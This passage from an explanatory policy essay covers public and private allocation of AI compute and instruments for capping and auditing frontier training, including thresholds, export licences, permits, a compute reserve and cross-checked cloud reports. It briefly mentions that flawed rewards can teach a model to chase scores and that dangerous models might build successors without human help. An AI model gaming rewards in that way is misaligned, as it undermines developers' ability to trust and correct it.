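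The comparison is limited because Google didn't assign teams or jobs to the two pools at random. The market doesn't guarantee anyone a set number of chips, so it suits jobs that can tolerate interruption. If teams with rigid schedules preferred the conventional pool, part of the difference reflects their work rather than the method of allocation. The study also doesn't measure the value of what the teams produced, and chips can be busy without doing useful work.

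The market also had drawbacks. It interrupted running jobs somewhat more often than fixed quotas did. In about 10% of cases, a team received enough quota but found too few free chips where its job had to run.

The market weights also involve central planning. In the last row of the first table, B gains ten chips because an administrator gave it more credits, a decision that was not determined by prices. A country lacks the agreement that Sivan and colleagues describe at Google, where everyone at least shares the aim of maximising value to the company and managers can settle disputes about what is valuable.

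Google owned both pools, so the study compares two mechanisms under one private owner. A ministry could run the same market on a public supercomputer, and a private company allocated compute through negotiated quotas for years.

### Hours or credits

Many public programmes award researchers a number of chip-hours. Sivan and colleagues prove that when teams hold hours rather than credits, the result can leave everyone worse off than necessary. In their simplest case, two teams share two chips for two periods, and each would like both chips throughout. The first team has a deadline in the first period and the second team has one in the second. An hour uses up the same amount of a team's allocation in either period, so teams can't show when their need is urgent, and each gets one chip in each period. With credits, each team would outbid the other before its own deadline, get both chips for that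 period, and end up with nearly twice as much value.

The proof that credits do better assumes that teams can predict their own needs and future prices. Credits therefore shift the forecasting to the teams, who know more about their own work.

Copying the scheme outside a company would also make cheating more likely. Google charges teams only for jobs that run, so a team could bid for a job too large ever to run and drive up the price for everyone else without paying anything. Google's rules forbid employees from deliberately disrupting others, but rival startups sharing a public machine would be more tempted to do so.

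### Public programmes in America, Europe and China

The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), avoided much of the forecasting problem by starting with existing machines. It opened as a pilot in January 2024 and gave researchers time on supercomputers at federal laboratories and universities, along with cloud credits and other help from companies.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. One of them, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The machines also had other users, and the time reserved for all the AI projects together came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold for a single model.

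The NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, counts more than 800 research projects. The NSF didn't report how many applicants it turned away, so unmet demand can't be estimated from these figures. Nagar and Eaves judge the resource too small even for large universities.

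NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026. It is instead becoming a permanent programme, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego, which will run a single portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing power. A federal task force had estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The centre's $7 million a year isn't directly comparable with that figure because it pays for coordination.

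A partner cloud company can add credits much faster than a government can build a machine, but it can also stop donating them when it has a better use for its chips. Donations are most likely to stop during a shortage, when researchers need them most.

Europe has chosen to own more of its capacity. EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and European countries, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves, and gives researchers free time on a network of supercomputers. Companies may apply if they commit to publishing their results. That condition fits the public-good argument because others can learn from the work that taxpayers supported.

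A seven-year budget gives a programme some protection from annual cuts, but the EU's began nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the EU had to add AI partway through. The AI Factories initiative, launched in late 2024, was to create 15 centres by 2026 and buy nine new supercomputers, tripling EuroHPC's AI capacity. The centres are also meant to help European startups and industry. Nagar and Eaves ask whether public compute should serve such firms, whose profits mostly go to their owners.

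China has planned on a larger scale. Its national computing network is meant to make compute a utility like electricity, and the state has designated eight regional hubs, with data centres in western provinces where clean energy is cheaper. Cities have also opened more than 30 AI computing centres. However, a city can meet a construction target without finding any users, so the number of centres doesn't show how many chips are in use. Nagar and Eaves also point to evidence that American export controls are causing shortages of advanced chips in China, which building more centres would not relieve.

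### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has published better figures on requests for compute. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on two main machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol (5,448 Nvidia chips) and Dawn in Cambridge (1,024 Intel chips). Startups backed by a government fund can also apply. In three months, they and other applicants submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

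If every chip in both machines ran day and night, they would supply about 57 million hours a year. In a single quarter, one group of users had therefore asked for more than a year's supply. In June 2026 the government doubled the compute for these startups.

Applicants requested about 335,000 hours on average, but because the hours are free, the requests probably overstate how much applicants value them. A Google team that asks for more chips has fewer credits left for later, while a startup that asks for more free hours gives up nothing unless a large request harms its chances. A public programme could give applicants a fixed budget of credits and charge more for busy periods, which would show officials which work is most urgent without favouring the richest applicants.

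UKRI, Britain's main research funder, describes in *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* how it divides 2 million hours among a separate set of awards. Projects may ask for 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months, so between 13 and 40 can win. Each applicant reviews an average of five rival proposals, under a system designed to keep their scores from affecting their own ranking. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers, gives the top tier priority, and can draw lots within the top and middle tiers when there aren't enough hours for everyone.

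This procedure uses some of the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked, because the reviewers do similar work themselves. Reviewers can often tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but a strict ranking of twenty strong proposals would be partly guesswork, so drawing lots is sensible. UKRI also withholds most of a newcomer's hours until the project has shown that it can use them, for instance by consuming 10,000 hours. But the procedure runs only once per competition, while the market at Google runs about once a minute.

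High utilisation may be the wrong aim for such a machine. A presentation published by ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing research programme, puts fast access ahead of total utilisation on Isambard-AI, so that researchers can try out ideas interactively. Some chips then have to be free when a researcher starts work. By the newsvendor rule, that is reasonable if an hour of a researcher's waiting costs more than an hour of an idle chip. Google's market suggests reducing the cost by filling the idle chips with jobs that the system can interrupt at once.

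### The supercomputer that Britain cancelled and revived

Britain has had more trouble building supercomputers than allocating time on them. Slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology give the University of Edinburgh's account of its plan for an exascale supercomputer, which would perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. Edinburgh first drafted a business case in August 2019. An official review recommended an exascale machine in March 2023, the chancellor announced £900 million for it and for AI, and in October the government chose Edinburgh as the site.

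In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the project. TechRadar's *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan* puts the cuts at £800 million for the supercomputer and £500 million for AIRR. PublicTechnology's *Money for new national supercomputer never existed minister says* (2025) reports that ministers said their predecessors had never set the money aside, and that the Conservatives denied this.

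The government later changed its mind. In April 2026 a minister promised up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The money is to pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of AIRR. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) estimates that the Edinburgh machine will cost £750 million to build and run. The machine will arrive 13 months late, according to The Stack's *UK's new supercomputer is coming 13 months too late, NAO report*.

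Five years passed between the first business case and the cancellation. At the pace of growth described earlier, a machine that matched the world's leading AI system in August 2019 would have had about 1% of the leading system's performance by August 2024. Frequent design revisions can keep a plan up to date, but each revision takes time.

The main failures in this case were a lack of committed money and too much optimism about how fast the work would go. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* summarises the auditors' complaints as fragmented funding and business cases that were "too optimistic". The official review had identified the need, and both governments eventually accepted it, so better forecasting in the ministry wouldn't have saved the project from a change of government.

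The expansion of AIRR may also be smaller than it sounds. A twentyfold increase between early 2025 and 2030 means growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year, no faster than public capacity was already growing worldwide. If companies continued at their recent pace for five years, their capacity would increase more than 140-fold.

### Whether awards follow politics

Critics of public programmes expect officials to give compute to projects that please ministers. Britain's rules make this possible. UKRI or the science ministry makes the final decision on awards, and either can pause a project to make way for "urgent national requirements". In its first invitation to users, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, UKRI said that a ministry panel would look for a range of topics among the early projects, including links to the government's missions. In a later call, *Sovereign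 AI AIRR launch opportunity*, the government left the judging to an independent panel of AI researchers but told them to favour projects in priority areas such as defence and materials.

This is political in the sense that elected governments choose what to spend public money on. It would be much worse if ministers rewarded allies or marginal constituencies, but the published rules are no evidence that they do. To test for this, an outsider would need both the reviewers' scores and the final awards, which would show whether officials often passed over higher-scoring projects and who benefited. UKRI could publish both without naming the unsuccessful applicants.

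Political aims are easier to see in what the government buys. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), DSIT's top civil servant, Emran Mian, said the ministry would once have bought whichever chips performed best for AIRR, probably from one or two American companies. The ministry now wants a machine that can use several kinds of chip, so that British firms can sell to it. In July, DSIT's *AIRR Heterogeneous Supercomputer Host Site Selection* (2026) invited sites to host such a machine.

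The policy might give Britain a second source of chips, but researchers may get less computing power for the money or have to adapt their software. A few chip firms gain a lot while each researcher loses a little, which is the pattern that capture theorists warn about. Davies and Vipra recommend both shielding public compute from industry lobbying and using purchases to support an industrial strategy. A ministry will find it hard to do both, because it has to learn largely from domestic firms what they can supply.

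In April 2025, the US NSF began terminating grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that these included grants for work on detecting deepfakes. The grants funded research, not compute, but NSF also leads NAIRR, so researchers who depend on NSF's support have reason to take the terminations into account.

Private allocation also reflects the priorities of the people in charge, as when an executive shifts chips from safety research to a product launch. But outsiders have a recognised right to ask a public body, unlike a private company, for its reasons.

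### When companies overbuild

Cancelled machines are one kind of planning failure, but private companies have more often failed by building too much. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, partly because many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That rate would have multiplied traffic by nearly 160 in two years, but traffic was doubling roughly once a year, which multiplies it by only four over the same period. Much of the cable carried no traffic for years, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

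Competition didn't prevent this error, because so many companies relied on the same wrong figure. Hayek's case for separate planners depends on each knowing something the others don't, so having many planners offers little protection when they all repeat one forecast.

It isn't yet clear whether AI companies are making a similar mistake. The Bank of England said in July 2026 that their investments would pay off only if many users adopted AI profitably, companies built the infrastructure effectively, and finance stayed easy to obtain (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Its governor, Andrew Bailey, had earlier said that today's AI companies, unlike the dotcom firms, have positive cash flows, but that this didn't mean they would all win (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*).

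Since then, borrowing has grown quickly. By early September 2026, companies worldwide had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt, more than twice the 2025 total, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank said the large data-centre companies alone were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt during the year. It called the sector's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* adds that some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the companies' balance sheets.

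Debt matters here because it can separate the people who make a forecast from the people who pay if it is wrong. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, using $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans that only the data centre secures. The centre has an even chance of being worth $14 billion or $4 billion. Ignoring interest, the outcomes in billions of dollars are:

| | Demand is high | Demand is low | Average | Money put in |
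|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lenders | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The project loses $1 billion on average, but the company gains $1 billion and its lenders lose $2 billion. Lenders who understood the odds would demand $12 billion back if demand was high, to make up for the chance of getting only $4 billion. The company would then get back an average of only $1 billion on the $2 billion it put in, so it wouldn't build. Opaque financing is dangerous because lenders who can't see the odds may charge too little.

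Losses could also reach people who never lent to an AI company. The Bank of England warned in November that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others, and in September that disappointment about AI could also hurt government bonds, because hopes of faster growth now support many countries' finances. But a drop of about 4–6% in major share indices over three months had so far had little effect on other markets, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

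### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If a public supercomputer stands idle, taxpayers bear the loss, which appears in an auditor's report. If the government fails to build one, researchers bear a loss that is harder to record, because it consists mostly of experiments that nobody ran. When a company overbuilds, its shareholders lose money first, then its lenders. If it builds too little, it loses customers to its rivals.

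As with evaluators, fear of blame for waste leads a ministry to build too little or delay the decision, while a company that fears falling behind will build for high demand. This is true even if both forecast equally well, so Britain's late supercomputer and the telecoms companies' unused cable are poor evidence about which sector predicts demand better. They do show that putting private money at risk gives companies a reason to correct mistakes but doesn't stop them from making very large ones.

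Later users can also gain from a private company's mistake. After the telecoms crash, internet companies bought fibre capacity cheaply from bankrupt firms. AI chips would stay useful for less time than fibre, which can last for decades, because a chip falls well behind newer ones within a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

A government can prepare for both a shortage and a glut of compute by owning some and renting the rest. Davies and Vipra recommend long-term funding with flexibility about how to spend it, which would let officials change the mix. For example, a ministry might own enough chips for the work that always needs doing, including sensitive tests of AI models, and keep half of its budget for renting. In a shortage, its own machines would keep running while rents rose. If AI companies built too much, rents would fall and the rental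 budget would buy much more computing power than planned.

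## Capping and auditing frontier compute for safety

Governments can influence AI by giving researchers more computing power, but also by monitoring or limiting the companies that already have plenty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring and limits. It compares compute with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, and quantifiable, since people can count chips and the hours they run. A few companies dominate the main steps in making AI chips, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

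The size of a training run affects how easily it can be detected. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and uses as much power as each chip in Colossus, the xAI cluster described earlier.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 50 megawatts |

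The physicist Steven Koonin argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI development has no unique footprint, and that outsiders can't distinguish a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters from one forecasting the weather. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or three months on 2,000 chips, and Koonin is probably right that this could escape notice. A cluster of 32,000 chips is much harder to hide, but an outsider who sees the building still can't tell whether its chips are training a model or answering users' requests. An auditor needs the operator's records to find out.

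### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things a government might do with compute. *Visibility* means knowing who has it and how they use it, for example through a register of chips. *Allocation* means changing who gets it, whether to help beneficial projects or to slow the whole field. *Enforcement* means preventing uses that break the rules. A government might limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it hard to link them into a large cluster, or require chips that cannot start a risky training run until several parties approve it.

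Some of these ideas are ready for trials and others still need basic research. Wrongly blocking a harmless model also does more harm than requiring reports from a harmless developer, because the public loses the model's benefits, whereas the developer loses only some staff time. A government that can't forecast well therefore has more reason to monitor compute than to restrict it.

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could expose personal data and trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs them. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls and using them only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs.

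### Thresholds, customer checks and export licences

The simplest instrument is a reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell an agency about any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. Whoever sets the number has to forecast how dangerous a model trained with that much compute will be for as long as the number stays in force. If the number is in a statute, correcting it takes a new law. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt universities and small firms, including any small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

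A second instrument makes cloud companies check their customers, much as banks do. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under President Biden described it as a warning sign if a customer based outside a list of approved countries wanted to train a model advanced enough to fall under export controls.

The Trump administration dropped that rule but issued another on 16 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That many chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is the EU's threshold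 for systemic risk.

An authority that caps compute has to forecast how many chips a customer needs to do something dangerous, and it can be slow to notice a gap in its rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power didn't count as exporting it. After the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022, a Chinese company could therefore still rent chips abroad that it couldn't import, and the bureau took four years to narrow the exemption.

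Customers can also avoid being reported by dividing their orders. If cloud companies must report anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips, a customer can rent 900 from each of four companies without being reported. Training one model across four companies' data centres would be slow and awkward, but thousands of small experiments would be easy to divide. An authority could work out the customer's total only if it received figures from every company.

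Export licences control where chips go. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The cap moves with American sales, so officials don't have to forecast demand. If American customers buy 400,000 units of a chip, Chinese customers may buy up to 200,000. But sales don't measure how dangerous a chip is. The Chinese quota would shrink if Americans lost interest in an older chip, even if it was still just as useful for training.

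The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to predict which chips will matter and how easily smugglers can divert them, and it has a poor record of correcting itself. It said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies asked whether a related licence requirement from 2023 still applied to some chips, and BIS had to issue guidance, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

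### Permits and a compute reserve

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, the economist Joel Christoph proposes a market in permits. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits to use it. The number of permits a run needs would depend on its risk, as judged by independent evaluators.

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and a standard permit covers 10²⁵ operations and costs $2 million. The developer with strong safeguards gets a risk multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 20 permits and pays $40 million. The other gets a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 60 permits and pays $120 million. The second developer would save $80 million on permits by matching the first one's safeguards, or by finding an evaluator lenient enough to give it the lower multiplier without them. A permit market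 would therefore need protections against biased evaluators even more than voluntary testing does.

The regulator has to forecast both the demand for compute and how much developers can achieve with each permit. The EU's carbon market, which Christoph uses as a model, began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price collapsed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. Christoph acknowledges that carbon markets took years to calibrate and that compute, unlike a pollutant, isn't itself harmful. A market with about five large buyers would also be thin, and the richest developer might buy permits mainly to hold back its rivals.

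A compute reserve would work like the rule some central banks use to make commercial banks hold part of their deposits in reserve. The authority could require each developer to keep, say, 10% of its chips available for safety tests and emergencies. If evaluators discovered a dangerous new ability, the authority could raise the share to 30% until developers had dealt with the problem. For OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, the reserve would rise from about 170,000 to 510,000.

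The authority would have to forecast how much capacity an emergency would need. It could change the percentage within days, which makes this the fastest of the five instruments to correct. If it owned the reserve, it could release chips just as quickly. But buying 170,000 of them would cost about $6 billion at Colossus's prices, and they would become outdated while they sat unused.

The comparison with central banks has limits. A compute authority can't create chips the way a central bank can create money. A central bank can also judge its decisions by published price and employment figures, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for AI risk. Without one, developers and politicians could dispute every change in the reserve, and the authority would have little evidence to defend itself.

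| Instrument | Who would run it | What the authority must forecast | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | An agency; developers count | How dangerous models of a given size will be | Years by statute; a year or less by agency review |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies, under government rules | How much rented compute is dangerous | Months to years |
| Export licences | BIS | Which chips matter, and where smugglers will send them | Months to years |
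| Tradable permits | A regulator sets the cap; developers trade | Demand for compute and gains in efficiency | Once per permit period, if the law allows |
| Compute reserve | An independent authority | How much capacity an emergency needs | Days to change a percentage; a year or more to buy chips |

### Whether to fix the amount or the price

A permit market fixes the amount of compute and lets the price vary, while a tax on compute does the reverse. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which approach is better when the authority doesn't know what compliance will cost.

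To apply this to AI, let the quantity be *restraint*, the amount of training compute that developers give up. Each extra unit of restraint prevents less harm than the one before, so the marginal benefit has a negative slope, B''. Each extra unit also costs developers more, because they give up their least valuable runs first, so the marginal cost has a positive slope, C''. If σ² is the variance of the authority's error about marginal cost, the advantage of a price over a cap is

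σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²).

A price is preferable if the result is positive, and a cap if it is negative. When σ² and C'' both equal 1, the result is −1 for a B'' of −3 and +0.25 for a B'' of −0.5.

Suppose the authority expects the last unit of restraint to cost 10 and prevent harm worth 10, so it either sets a cap that requires that amount of restraint or sets a tax of 10. Restraint then turns out to cost 1 more per unit than expected. Under the cap, developers still have to comply. Under the tax, they give up one unit less, because paying the tax is cheaper than the last unit of restraint.

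| | B'' = −3 | B'' = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost saved on that unit | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Average harm it would have prevented | 11.5 | 10.25 |
| Gain from using a tax instead of a cap | −1 | +0.25 |

If restraint costs 1 less than expected, developers do too much of it under the tax, and the results are the same. The general rule is to use a price when marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and a quantity when it is steeper (restated in Weitzman 2019, *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*).

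The marginal benefit of limiting training runs would be steep if runs above a certain size were dangerous, for instance because they produced models that could build their own successors without human help. Keeping every developer just below that size would be worth far more than the same amount of restraint elsewhere, so a cap would be better than a tax. If the main harm were something like fraud, which might grow gradually with compute, marginal benefit would be fairly flat and a tax might be better. Marginal cost would be steep if a small cut forced developers to abandon very valuable models, and flat if they could use smaller runs at little loss.

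Nobody has measured either slope. No AI catastrophes have occurred from which to estimate how harm rises with compute. Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, and no government has taxed it, so economists can't observe how developers would respond to a tax. Bids in Google's internal chip market could provide part of the answer for one company, because they show how much compute its teams want at different prices, though these are in credits rather than dollars.

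The formula also assumes that the authority's errors about cost and benefit are uncorrelated. For AI they probably aren't, because a training run that turns out to be unexpectedly valuable is likely to produce an unexpectedly capable model, which may be more dangerous. A tax then allows the most compute when restraint matters most. Accounting for this correlation reduces the tax's advantage over a cap by the covariance of the two errors divided by C''. With a covariance of 0.5, the advantage in the example falls from +0.25 to −0.25, so a cap is better even though marginal benefit is fairly flat.

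Weitzman's 2019 paper extends the rule to several jurisdictions that harm one another, and finds that each can still choose according to its own slopes if their uncertainties are independent. That condition probably fails for AI too, because a new training method would surprise every government at once.

### How thresholds lose their meaning

A cap, tax or threshold based on operation counts works as intended only if an operation achieves about the same from one year to the next. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, which makes it hard to believe that the condition holds.

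The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore still cover Anthropic's best model but miss others that would have led the field a few months earlier.

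Sam McCandlish of Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from IT之家, quotes him as saying that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, an earlier law on frontier AI, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

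Lowering the compute threshold once would help only temporarily, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. In 2025, Ball put these efficiency gains at about 400% a year. If developers need only a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same ability, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 6 × 10²⁴ in two. The cluster needed to train it in 90 days would shrink from 32,000 chips to 8,000 and then to 2,000, about the size that Koonin says nobody could recognise. Under these assumptions, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 20 months of progress.

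Efficiency gains measured at the frontier may overstate how quickly small developers could catch up, and therefore how much danger they pose. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If small clusters benefit this much less from new methods, compute would remain a useful barrier for longer.

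Thresholds can also fail when developers change how they train models. Ball notes that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of trial-and-error training. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it isn't always clear what counts as one model. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, which avoids both problems but could miss a new company with one very capable model.

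### Other measures of progress

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on a series of limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss falls when algorithms improve, so a limit on it wouldn't become outdated in the same way.

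But loss ignores the later training that made reasoning models so capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only the first stage of training might push them to rely more on the second, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into fragments, so companies' figures are hard to compare.

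Switching from a compute limit to a loss limit would still require forecasting. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit that looked seven years away at the old pace would have been about one year away at the new one.

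Research compute may matter as much as the compute used to train the final model. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic ruled out growth in training compute as the reason its models were improving faster, and METR's researchers guessed that AI's contribution to research was the main cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more chips for their experiments. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half, and Tadepalli concludes that governments should consider limiting research compute.

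Tadepalli's calculation uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by AI. Halving research compute would slow progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same. But if AI quadrupled the amount of labour while research compute stayed fixed, progress would still more than double. A cap on research compute would therefore slow research without stopping it from accelerating, at least in this model.

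Such a cap would also be harder to audit. A huge training run is conspicuous, but research consists of many small jobs that share chips with customer requests and safety tests, so an auditor would need to know how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this division and letting outside evaluators monitor it.

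### Who should audit compute

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. A compute audit could show when training begins, because the data centre's logs would record tens of thousands of chips starting work on one job.

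Cloud companies already have many of these logs. Christoph points out that they measure customers' use to the chip-hour for billing, so they could report it at little extra cost. Their records are especially valuable because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware.

The largest cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Google develops frontier models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud company that inspected a rival's training runs could learn its plans. If it inspected a developer it partly owned, it would lose money by reporting a violation. Even without an investment, it would risk losing a very large customer by reporting one, as Gujarat's auditors did. These conflicts are serious if the cloud company judges whether a developer has broken a rule, but much less so if it only passes on meter readings, which others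 can check.

Governments can demand records, enter buildings and punish false statements. Koonin doubts that these powers give them as much control over developers as bank supervisors have over banks, because an AI company could move abroad. Moving would be difficult for a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, especially while the United States requires licenses to export them. Koonin's objection is stronger for foreign developers, which an American auditor can't inspect.

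Staffing is a more immediate difficulty. Ball complained in 2025 that BIS was underfunded, though the bureau has since become more aggressive in enforcing export rules. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and it carried out 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year.

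The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still short of staff. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The administration asked for 370 more enforcement posts and an increase in enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts the request for the whole bureau at $450 million, up from $235 million in 2026.

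According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the request would raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65 but doesn't mention the backlog of licence applications. Officers abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 checks that year. If there were 25 of them, each did an average of about 65 checks, or more than one a week, on goods of every kind.

More officers would help the bureau find smuggled chips, but wouldn't enable it to audit compute. An officer who visits a data centre can confirm that a server is still in its rack, but finding out what it has computed takes someone who can recognise a training run in the logs. The bureau also seems to be losing industry as a source of technical knowledge. Powers (2026) says in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement more and engaging with industry less.

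Tax authorities compare what employers and employees report so that they don't have to rely on either party alone. A compute auditor could do the same with developers and cloud companies. Suppose a developer declares 60 million chip-hours for the year, while its three cloud suppliers report 25, 20 and 35 million. The undeclared 20 million hours would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold. The government could collect the reports, require an explanation for the gap, and appoint a private auditor to examine the developer's logs. It would need only a small staff to compare the figures, and neither the developer nor its suppliers would choose the auditor.

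This comparison doesn't work for Google, Meta or xAI when they train models on their own chips, since there is no supplier to send a second set of figures. The auditor would have to use records from chip makers and electricity companies, but these show only how much capacity a company has, not how it uses it, so the auditor would also need direct access to the data centre's logs and some way to check that the company hadn't altered them.
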